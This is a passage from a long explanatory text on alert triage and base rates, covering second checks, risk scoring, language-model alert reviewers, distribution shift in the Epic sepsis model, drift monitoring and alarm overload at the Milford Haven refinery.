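A budget also makes it easy to claim success by closing more alerts. Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing filters by how much they shorten the queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks. They say this rate is typically below 2% in production systems.

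### Second checks and shared errors

A second check can remove false alerts while losing few true ones. Suppose a second check follows the detector in the running example and passes 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. About 8.6 of the 9 true alerts and 20 of the 1,000 false ones get through, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 30%. If software does the checking and analysts handle 12 alerts an hour, reviewing the remaining alerts takes under two and a half analyst-hours a day instead of 84. The system then catches 85.5% of real events, down from 90%.

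The 2% rate has to hold for harmless cases that the detector has already flagged. These look the most like real cases, so a checker that passes 2% of ordinary harmless cases may pass far more of them. If it shares the detector's weaknesses and passes 20% of the false alerts, about 200 remain and precision reaches only 4%. The check's likelihood ratio in the odds formula falls from 47.5 to 4.75. Running the same classifier again on the same image has a ratio of 1, because it will repeat all its mistakes.

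New evidence is therefore usually more useful than a second check of the same evidence. A second camera angle may show that a dark shape is an umbrella, while a second program looking at the same blurred frame may repeat the first one's mistake. Hauskrecht and colleagues used a version of this in their hospital alerts, requiring a treatment decision to look unusual at two successive daily assessments. The second assessment used another day of patient data but also delayed the alert, and that delay would be unacceptable for a gun alert.

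A second check by a language model can introduce more mistakes than it corrects. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack on a test network. The model could search the network's records before deciding whether to close each alert or send it to an analyst. In one set-up, it then reviewed its own decisions and changed 95 of them, correcting 16 mistakes and making 79 correct decisions wrong. It had found no new record in 74 of those 95 cases. In another set-up, the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, which corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. A majority vote over three separate investigations missed 54% of the attack alerts, compared with 40% for a single short investigation.

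People can also stop judging independently of the machine. Bono deliberately gave some malicious emails a false software verdict of "not malicious". Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts who worked without the software missed 17%. When harmless emails had a false verdict of "malicious", the two groups misjudged them about as often, at 54% with the software and 48% without it. A reviewer who is supposed to catch the machine's misses should probably decide before seeing its answer.

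### Waiting for several matches

Another way to gather evidence is to wait for several alerts about the same account. Apple's 2021 plan, which the company later abandoned, required several matches before review.

Requiring several matches before sending an alert makes false alerts much rarer. Suppose software wrongly matches 1 harmless image in 1,000 to a list of illegal ones, and an account holds 1,000 harmless images. The chance of at least one false match is 63%, of five or more about 0.4%, and of ten or more about 1 in 9 million.

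These numbers depend on the errors being independent. Suppose the owner takes pictures in bursts of ten, so similar that the software matches either all ten or none. The 1,000 images then count as 100 independent ones, and the chance of ten false matches rises from 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 10. Counting near-identical images once would solve this particular problem, but the designers would first have to know about it, and a high average accuracy would not reveal it.

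Another objection to the design is that it deliberately excludes anyone with fewer matches than the threshold. If the software recognises 90% of listed images, someone with exactly ten has only a 35% chance of reaching a threshold of ten. Anyone able to put files into another person's account could also deliberately push that account over the threshold.

### Risk scores, grouping and ranking

Security teams apply the same idea to users and machines through risk-based alerting. Each suspicious event adds to the risk score of a user or machine, and the system alerts an analyst only when that score passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data might each mean little, but all three on one computer within a day may indicate an intruder.

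Canale tested one formula for adding up such signals. If r is the current risk and w the weight of a new signal, the new risk is 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w). Two signals with a weight of 0.3 produce a risk of 0.51, and ten produce 0.97. The formula treats the signals as independent, so a backup program that triggers the same rule ten times every night would look like an almost certain attack. Canale therefore gave less weight to rules that fire often, so that a rule firing 90 times a day counted for a tenth of its normal weight. This cut false alerts to 30 a day, from 290 with a milder reduction, and still found 62% of attacks. Risk scores also fell as evidence aged, and raising the time they took to halve from one hour to 24 increased false alerts from about 10 a day to 120.

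Linking related people, devices and accounts helped detect attacks that moved between systems. Within the budget of ten false alerts a day, the share of these attacks found rose from 62% to 81%. For attacks confined to one kind of system, it rose by only three percentage points. But the rules had been tuned to find these kinds of attack. On ten attack types that Canale wrote after the tuning, the linking method's detection rate at its normal setting fell from 97% to 30%. On real login records, which came from one source and lacked links between people and devices, Canale's methods found a test team's simulated intrusion within the budget only once.

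Uetz and colleagues turned risk-based alerting into a ranking, so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. They scored each alert by its severity, by how many alerts and types of alert occurred close together, and by how rare or irregular the alert was. Across eight sets of alerts, a weighted combination of these scores averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. They chose the weights for each set using only the other seven, which makes the result more credible.

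In the set with the lowest share of true alerts, 44 of 9,186 were true. Reviewing the top 10% of the ranking would catch 43 of them, while sorting by severity would catch about 29. In another set, the top 10% contained 50 of 51 true alerts. Ranking would greatly reduce the number of alerts to review, but even with an AUROC of 0.99 in the first set, an analyst would review about 919 alerts to find the 43, and about 95% of the reviewed alerts would be false.

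The ranking is also much weaker when someone needs the answer at once. The best version judged each alert partly by what happened afterwards, typically over the next half hour. When it could use only earlier alerts, its average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than sorting by severity. Uetz and colleagues call this loss manageable, but it would remove most of the benefit in an emergency. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, and in one of them 98% of the alerts were true. No analysts took part. Companies that use risk-based alerting have reported good results, including a rise in the share of true alerts from 7% to 33%, but Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial products.

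Grouping alerts does not help if the groups are then ranked poorly. *CT0* (2026) combined 1.59 million alerts from test networks into 47,064 groups, each covering one machine and one type of alert over five minutes. A language model then chose about a quarter of the groups for review, which included 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks. Random selection would have found about 25%, and choosing the groups with the most alerts found 42.4%. The model was given only the type of alert and a rough count.

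Counting did well partly because the intruders in the data scan web servers and set off large numbers of alerts. The alerts came from a collection by the Austrian Institute of Technology. Uetz and colleagues used one scenario from the same collection, and on one of its two sets of alerts, treating rare alert types as suspicious put the attacks at the very bottom of the ranking. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the same scenario to generate their 1,247 alerts. Because these tests share a source, they are not fully independent evidence, and none of them shows how well ranking would work against an intruder who sets off few alerts.

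### Language models as first reviewers

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on sorting true alerts from false ones. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alerts, but the test sets were small. At least one score rests on 30 false alerts, and by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 30 would show only that the model probably lets through fewer than 10% of false alerts.

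Tsegai and colleagues found that, in one common set-up, GPT-4.1 closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30% when at least one search returned something. The model treated a lack of records as a sign that nothing was wrong. Since most alerts were harmless, this usually produced the right answer, which made the weakness hard to notice.

They then built a system that divides the work between several copies of the model. One investigates and commits to a decision, another challenges the decision without seeing the reasoning, and a third judges the case or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires either evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently thorough search. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The published rates imply about 230 alerts, about 12 of them false.

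The system may well do worse elsewhere. The team designed it after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so an analyst who escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Attacks made up 18% of the sample. If only one alert in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, the system's precision would be about 8%.

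Canale's simulation measured how many real attacks a language model removes from the queue along with the false alerts. Over a day and a half, the earlier stages detected 39 attacks and raised 49 false alerts. Google's Gemini 4 closed 44 of the false alerts but left 12 of the 39 attacks with no alert. A smaller Gemini model closed 45 false alerts and lost 17 attacks. Gemini 4 therefore closed fewer than four false alerts for each attack it lost, which is far too few if missing an attack is as bad as 100 false alerts. But the simulation had an unusually large number of attacks, 73 in all. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the model made errors at the same rates, it would close about 370 false alerts for each attack lost, and it would be worth using by the same standard.

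Restricting which alerts the model could close worked better in the same simulation. Canale's final design sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Of the 127 attacks detected in three simulated periods, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 also reached them, and false alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, the design kept four attacks from reaching analysts.

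### Tests with working analysts

Most of these systems have never been tested with staff on the job. Bono's trial used 167 professional analysts, but each judged 25 emails on a survey platform rather than during a live shift. With the software's help, they found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from hiding emails that the software classified as harmless.

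Bono concludes that the gain doesn't reduce protection, but the results don't establish this. The original software made no errors on the 93 emails used in the trial, so the headline figure is based on a perfect filter. When Bono assumed that the software caught 80% of malicious emails, the combined system caught 70%, while analysts working alone caught 79%. The difference was not statistically significant in a trial of this size. But with that filter, one malicious email in five never reaches the analysts, so they can't catch it.

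Most reports on systems in live use describe large reductions in workload. *Carbon Filter* (2025) describes a system that thousands of customers of a security product already use and reports that it removes more than 82% of false alerts. Ndichu and colleagues list the study of DeepCASE, an older system that groups events, among the few peer-reviewed studies that involved analysts. Analysts judged clusters of similar events instead of each event, which cut their workload by about 90%.

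The largest live test that also reports misses comes from the security company Sophos. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) trained a classifier, not a language model, on analysts' earlier decisions. Over six months, the classifier processed about 3.1 million alerts for a centre that protects many client organisations, and it automatically closed 61% of the alerts with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

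Even a rate of 1.36% can mean many mistakes. In an earlier six-month set of the company's alerts, analysts had judged about 13% worth investigating. If the live alerts were similar and the 1.36% is a share of those worth investigating, the system wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts. Many of these mistakes probably did no harm, because an investigation in the earlier data involved about five alerts on average, and another alert from the same investigation may have reached an analyst. But Turcotte and colleagues trained the system to predict what analysts would do. If analysts habitually close a certain kind of attack alert, the system will learn to close it too, and this will count as a success when its decisions are compared with theirs.

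## What changes when the data shift

So far, the sensitivity and false-positive rate in the running example have been fixed. But both are measured on particular data, and the data a detector receives in use may differ from the data its developers built and tuned it on. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. It can multiply false alerts or make the detector miss real events, even when nobody has changed the software or the threshold.

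### Three kinds of shift

In label shift, the base rate changes, but real events and harmless cases each look the same as before. For a camera system that looks for guns, this would happen if more people started carrying guns past the same cameras. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of software that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, but one January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of new patients. The disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more people have it.

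A pure label shift changes precision but not sensitivity or the false-positive rate. If real events in the running example rise from 10 to 100 a day, the detector raises 90 true alerts instead of 9, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 8%. The total number of alerts rises only from 1,009 to 1,090, so a manager who watches the total could easily overlook a tenfold increase in real events.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input is as likely as before to be a real event. For example, more people carry umbrellas past the cameras on rainy days. A blurred picture of an umbrella is no more likely to show a gun than in dry weather, but the classifier processes many more such pictures, so its false-positive rate rises.

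In concept drift, the meaning of an input changes. Suppose a classifier that screens chat messages has learned that a certain phrase often comes from people planning an attack. If a hit song then uses the phrase, most people who type it will be quoting the lyrics.

Label shift and concept drift are easy to confuse, because a change in the base rate also changes how worrying an input is. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, even if pneumonia causes no more coughing than usual. Here the base rate explains the whole change, and a simple formula can correct for it. But the hit song changes what harmless messages look like, so knowing the new base rate would not repair the classifier.

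### Correcting predicted odds for a new base rate

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the standard correction. When there are only two possibilities, event or no event, it is easiest to write in odds:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

For a base rate b, the base-rate odds are b ÷ (1 − b). The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. The predicted odds already include the base-rate odds of the training data, so the correction divides by those and multiplies by the new base-rate odds.

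The correction can be very large, because developers often train classifiers on data in which real events are far more common than they are in use. Suppose half the training cases were real events, which is odds of 1 to 1, and the classifier gives a new case a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate in use is 1 in 100,000, the corrected odds are about 1 to 11,000, or a probability of 0.009%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alert, the cut-off for alerting is a corrected probability of about 1%. The classifier would have to output about 99.9% to reach it.

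Since the formula multiplies all the odds by the same number, it never changes the order of the cases. A team that only needs to decide which cases become alerts can get the same result by moving the threshold.

The correction fails if either the original probabilities or the estimate of the new base rate is wrong. It also requires real events and harmless cases to each look the same as they did in the training data. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that such methods may fail when this condition isn't met. The umbrellas and the hit song break it by changing how the harmless cases look.

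### Small shifts and strict thresholds

If the scores of harmless cases follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), a threshold of 3.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as in the running example. If a new camera or a change of season raises every harmless score by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 0.48%, and the million daily cases produce about 4,800 false alerts instead of 1,000. If the scores of real events don't change, precision drops from 0.9% to 0.2%. At 12 alerts an hour, reviewing the day's alerts takes about 400 hours instead of 84.

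The same shift does more damage when the threshold is stricter.

| Threshold | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 0.0083% | 8.3 times |

This happens because the curve falls more steeply, relative to its height, the further out it goes. If the scores shift by d, the height of the curve at a threshold t grows by a factor of e^(td − d²/2). When d is 0.5, this factor is about 2 at the loosest threshold in the table and 7.4 at the strictest. The false-positive rate, which is the area under the curve beyond the threshold, grows by a slightly larger factor.

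An increase in spread has a similar effect. If the harmless scores become 10% more spread out around the same average, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 3.09 rises from 0.1% to about 0.25%, and someone monitoring only the average score would not notice the change.

Real scores need not follow a bell curve. If the tail falls off exponentially, a given shift multiplies false alerts by the same factor at every threshold. If the tail is even heavier, the factor shrinks as the threshold gets stricter. But whatever the shape of the curve, a small increase in the false-positive rate can multiply false alerts from detectors for rare events, because their rates are usually very low to begin with. Suppose an update makes the software wrongly flag an extra 0.4% of harmless cases. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% would produce 8% more false alerts, which staff might not notice. A detector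 with a rate of 0.1% would produce five times as many as before.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case comes from hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

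Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. These figures imply a precision of about 12% and a false-positive rate of about 17%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Doctors had often already spotted the infection, and only 183 of the patients the model correctly identified had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

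The developer had reported much better performance, but distribution shift may not explain all of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the start of sepsis differently, using billing codes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the area under the curve in published evaluations of this version ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

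In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts because nurses had complained of too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
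|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43% and had reached 1,504 a day two weeks later. Wong, Cao and colleagues say that cancelled routine operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. Cancellations alone can't explain it, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of those who remained. The rest of the rise must come from patients who were sicker, or whose model inputs looked more like those of sepsis patients.

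The evidence that the extra alerts were false is weaker than accounts of the case suggest. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls them spurious and says that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift. This is an informed judgement, since a co-author chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off. But the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and it notes that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Some of the alerts may have correctly identified very sick people whom staff were already watching, and for whom a procedure designed around bacterial sepsis was of little use. The mix of patients, the rate of serious illness and the meaning of a fever all changed within the same few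 weeks, and alert counts alone can't show how much each change contributed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version, so most of the new version's alerts were still false. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

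Even with local training, results varied widely between hospitals. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so neither could safely use the other's threshold. Base rates do not explain the differences in precision. After exclusions, sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan (4.1%) as at MetroHealth in Cleveland (1.8%), but precision was lower at Michigan, at 13% against 20%, because its false-positive rate was 17% and MetroHealth's was 4%. With MetroHealth's false-positive rate, Michigan would have had a precision of about 39%. Michigan's test covered a single specialist hospital, and Wong, Currey and colleagues think that complex patients and hospital-acquired infections are harder to predict.

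Another 2026 evaluation shows that the base rate can change when only the definition of sepsis changes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. Of 198,494 visits, 2.9% involved sepsis by the definition most researchers use, but only 1.2% by the definition behind US hospital quality reports. Precision was 11.4% by the research definition and 6.8% by the other. A hospital that switched definitions would seem to have had a large label shift, although its patients were the same. The model's scores also weren't probabilities (a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk), so nobody could put them directly into the odds formula.

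### Updates, new users and people who adapt

A pandemic is an extreme cause of shift, but Finlayson and colleagues list many less obvious ones, and software updates are among the hardest to spot. A routine update to a patient-records system can change how it defines a variable, and a model that relies on the variable then makes wrong predictions without any error message. Hardware matters too, since one model for hip fractures turned out to rely on which scanner had taken the X-ray. An update that changed the brightness or compression of security footage could presumably affect a gun detector in the same way.

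New users can add many false alerts while barely changing the overall statistics. Suppose 1% of the million daily cases come from a new group whose harmless cases score two standard deviations higher on average, perhaps because its members write in a dialect missing from the training data. About 14% of the group's harmless cases exceed the threshold of 3.09. Its 10,000 cases therefore produce about 1,380 false alerts, more than the other 990,000 cases combined, so most of the people wrongly flagged would belong to the new group. The average score over all cases rises by only 0.02.

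Language also changes among existing users. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) mentions that the mix of topics on social media changes with trends and with who is posting. New slang can cause false alerts, for example when a violent-sounding compliment becomes popular among teenagers. The system may also miss threats that use a new code word for a weapon.

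Some people change their behaviour because of the detector. Fraudsters change their methods, and someone who knows that a platform scans for certain words can avoid them. This kind of shift is dangerous because it barely changes the number of alerts. If adaptation halved the sensitivity in the running example from 90% to 45%, the detector would miss four or five more real events a day, but the daily total would only fall from about 1,009 alerts to about 1,004. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 32 from one day to the next.

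Staff who receive alerts also adapt. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis they used to judge the model. An alert could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the second version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, though the old version had already been raising alerts at all four sites.

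### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration means re-estimating the probability that a case with a given score is real. If 10% of cases with a certain score used to be real and now 5% are, the team lowers the probability for that score from 10% to 5%. This usually doesn't change how the cases rank. It can help the team reset the threshold to reflect the harm done by false alarms and missed detections, but it can't make the classifier better at telling an umbrella from a gun.

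Recalibration also requires recent cases with confirmed outcomes. In the running example, collecting 100 true alerts would take about 11 days, and staff would have to check about 11,200 alerts, which is about 930 hours of work at 12 alerts an hour. This sample would not include missed events.

When the meaning of an input has changed, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data. Retraining requires even more cases with known outcomes, and the retrained model needs a new threshold because its scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently in a new setting before staff see its output, as the Boston hospitals did. The better results of Epic's second version are encouraging for local training, but how much it helped is unclear, because Epic also changed the type of model and all four sites in the larger study used locally trained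 versions.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

Checking outcomes is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to infer the base rate from the classifier's output alone. The oldest method works backwards from the share of cases that trigger an alert. If q is that share, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

base rate = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

The same approach works for classifiers with more than two categories. Lipton and colleagues proved that, if the shift is a pure label shift, the approach gives the right answer with enough data, even when the classifier's probabilities are very inaccurate.

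Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities themselves. It starts with the old base rate, corrects every prediction with the odds formula and averages the corrected probabilities to estimate the new base rate. It then repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. They tested both methods on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the repeated correction estimated 14.7% and the older method 18.1%. Even so, correcting the predictions with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% the true base rate would have given.

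*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) says that the repeated correction assumes calibrated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues offer a less demanding method, which starts from the classifier's most confident answers and counts the most likely label for each case. It did better than the repeated correction on two standard sets of small images. But a well-calibrated detector of very rare events would hardly ever put the probability of a real event above 50%, so this method would count nearly every alert in the running example as harmless.

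The older method is also unreliable when events are rare. With 10 real events among a million cases a day, only 9 of the alerts are true, while the daily total varies by about 32. The resulting estimate of real events is typically off by about 35, more than three times the true number. Averaging the estimates over about 310 days would reduce the typical error to 2 events a day, if nothing else changed in that time. The method also requires a very accurate false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.11% and the team uses 0.1%, the formula gives about 121 real events a day instead of 10.

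The method fails badly when the harmless cases shift by half a standard deviation. The detector raises about 4,800 alerts a day. Because the formula still uses a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it attributes the increase to real events and estimates about 4,200 of them a day. If the team then recalculated precision with this base rate, it would get 79%, when the real figure was 0.2%. An automatic correction of this kind would therefore increase staff's trust in the alerts when nearly all of them were false.

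### Holding the number of alerts constant

A simpler remedy is a fixed alert budget, in which the threshold moves to keep the number of alerts the same. This protects staff from a sudden increase in alerts and doesn't require outcomes or probabilities.

Adjusting the threshold to keep the total number of alerts steady works fairly well when only the harmless cases have shifted. Suppose the scores of real events also follow a bell curve, with the same spread and an average that gives a sensitivity of 90% at the original threshold. After the half-standard-deviation shift, keeping the total near 1,009 means raising the threshold from 3.09 to about 3.59, which lowers sensitivity to about 78%. Staff avoid some 3,800 false alerts a day but miss about 1.2 more real events. This is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 3,200 times as bad as a false alert.

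But the same rule hides a real surge. Suppose real events jump from 10 a day to 1,000, while the harmless cases stay as they were. With a fixed threshold, the detector would find 900 of the real events, and total alerts would nearly double, to about 1,900. If the total is held constant, the threshold rises and the detector finds about 800, missing 200 instead of 100, while the manager sees the same daily count as before the surge. A reviewer who checked the alerts carefully would probably notice that most had suddenly become true, but would also need a way to report it.

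The hospitals in the 24-hospital study would have faced this problem in spring 2020. Holding alerts at their earlier level of 953 a day would have removed 410 of the 1,363 daily alerts, and nobody had yet measured how many of those 410 were for patients in danger. A safer version of the rule would limit the alerts sent to staff but also record how many cases exceeded the old threshold, and require an investigation if that number jumped.

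### Monitors that watch for drift

Software can also watch for shifts and warn the team that runs the detector. Lipton and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's outputs on new data with its outputs on old data, using a statistical test whose rate of false warnings the team sets in advance. Saerens and colleagues tried a related test with that rate set at 1%. It gave a warning in all ten trials whenever the base rate had moved at least 10 percentage points from the original 50%, and in none when the base rate hadn't moved. In the running example, a tenfold rise in real events moves the base rate by only 0.009 percentage points.

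Drift monitors also have a base-rate problem. Suppose a monitor runs once a week, detects 80% of harmful shifts, and gives a false warning in 5% of the weeks without one. If a harmful shift begins in 1 week in 100, only about 14% of the warnings are true. A stricter test helps, but false warnings still add up across many monitors. Wong, Currey and colleagues report 731 hospitals using Epic's second version. If each ran one weekly test with a 1% rate of false warnings, the group would get about seven false warnings a week. A team that tracks dozens of variables would run many more than one test a week.

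With enough data, a monitor will also warn of real changes that are too small to matter. If the average score rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation, comparing two days with a million cases each will almost certainly detect the change. At a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations, that change adds only about 34 false alerts a day to the usual 1,000.

Choosing what to monitor matters more than how sensitive the test is. Dutta and colleagues checked the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves each week and found no drift over almost six months. Both measures depend only on how the cases rank. If an update raised every score by the same amount, neither would change, even though the number of false alerts at a fixed threshold might multiply. The daily alert count would show that shift at once, but it would barely change if offenders learned to avoid detection. To detect that, someone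 has to check for real events among the cases that triggered no alert.

At Michigan, the nurses gave the warning. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy to report such problems and telling whoever reports one what happened as a result. They also want clinicians to say when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement, which they can do only if they still read the alerts.

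## When alerts arrive faster than staff can handle them

The Michigan nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts, and nobody established how many of those alerts were false. People may leave an alert unanswered because they no longer believe it or because they have no time. A more accurate detector can restore their trust, but staff can be overloaded even when every alert is true. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where eleven people died in an explosion and fire in April 2010. Many gas alarms sounded at once. The equipment worked as designed, but the alarms overwhelmed the operator on duty.

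Better precision can add to the workload. A true alert often takes longer to handle than a false one, because staff have to deal with the event after confirming it.

### Arrival rate, service rate and backlog

The arrival rate is the number of alerts that come in over a given time, and the service rate is the number that staff can handle in that time. When the arrival rate is higher, the backlog grows by the difference. If each reviewer handles 12 alerts an hour, as Erbacher assumes, ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts can handle 960 alerts a day. The running example produces 1,009 alerts a day, so the backlog grows by 49 each day.

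If the team keeps unreviewed alerts and takes the oldest first, the backlog reaches 1,470 after 30 days, about a day and a half of work. After a year it is nearly 18,000, and a new alert waits almost 19 days for review. If the team instead discards unreviewed alerts each night, it loses about 160 true alerts a year, assuming the discarded alerts are a random selection.

These results depend heavily on how long each alert takes. At four minutes per alert instead of five, the same ten people could handle 1,200 a day and would have time to spare. At six minutes they could handle only 800, and the backlog would grow by 209 a day. Erbacher mentions the argument that analysts can skip most false alerts at a glance, but says nobody has validated it.

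### Why average capacity is not enough

An eleventh reviewer would raise capacity to 1,056 alerts a day, which is enough on average. Alerts would still wait, because they arrive at uneven intervals and reviewers can't use quiet periods to handle alerts that haven't come in yet.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how long the waits become. Take a single reviewer who is busy for a share ρ of the time. If alerts arrive at random and most take a short time to handle but a few take long, then

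average wait = average handling time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

With a handling time of five minutes, the average wait is 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. Waits are shorter in a team because any free reviewer can take the next alert. The table applies the equivalent formula for teams, Erlang C, to the running example. In this calculation, the 1,009 alerts arrive at random around the clock and reviewers are spread evenly over three shifts.

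| Reviewers per day | On duty at once | Daily capacity | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1,152 | 88% | 7.4 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 1,440 | 70% | 1.3 minutes |
| 18 | 6 | 1,728 | 58% | 21 seconds |

A seven-minute wait hardly matters for uploaded images but is far too long for a suspected gun in a school. A team that wants to answer within seconds has to accept that its reviewers will be idle around 40% of the time. A manager who sees only the idle time may be tempted to cut the team to 12, which would make the average wait about 20 times longer.

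Real alerts also come in bursts, because one cause can trigger many of them. Suppose a software update sets off 240 extra alerts within a few minutes. Averaged over a week, that is only 34 more a day, but a team with four people on duty handles 48 an hour, so the last alert in the burst waits about five hours. Because 42 new alerts arrive every hour, the team can reduce the backlog by only about six an hour, and clearing it takes around 40 hours. With six people on duty, clearing it would take eight hours.

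Average alarm rates hide these episodes. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives an example of a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under its action threshold of 18. A timeline of the same data showed long periods with unacceptable alarm rates.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had such a burst of alerts on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator. An electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected units but tried to keep one running.

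A control valve on that unit was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose only open outlet was the pressure-relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The flare system couldn't handle so much liquid, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm began disrupting the plant.

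HSE's full report (1997) recorded 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on them. They did not realise that a shut outlet was causing the vessel to fill. The information they needed was spread across many displays, and none of the control panel's graphics gave a proper overview.

Besides the alarms, HSE blames poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and the attempts to keep the unit running. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of finding the fault, although the valve would still have failed to open.

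### What the standards count as an alarm

Three documents set the usual rules for alarms in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals. EEMUA 191 is a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the guide is now in its fourth edition. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is an international one. British inspectors may look for evidence that a site follows EEMUA 191 or something equally effective.

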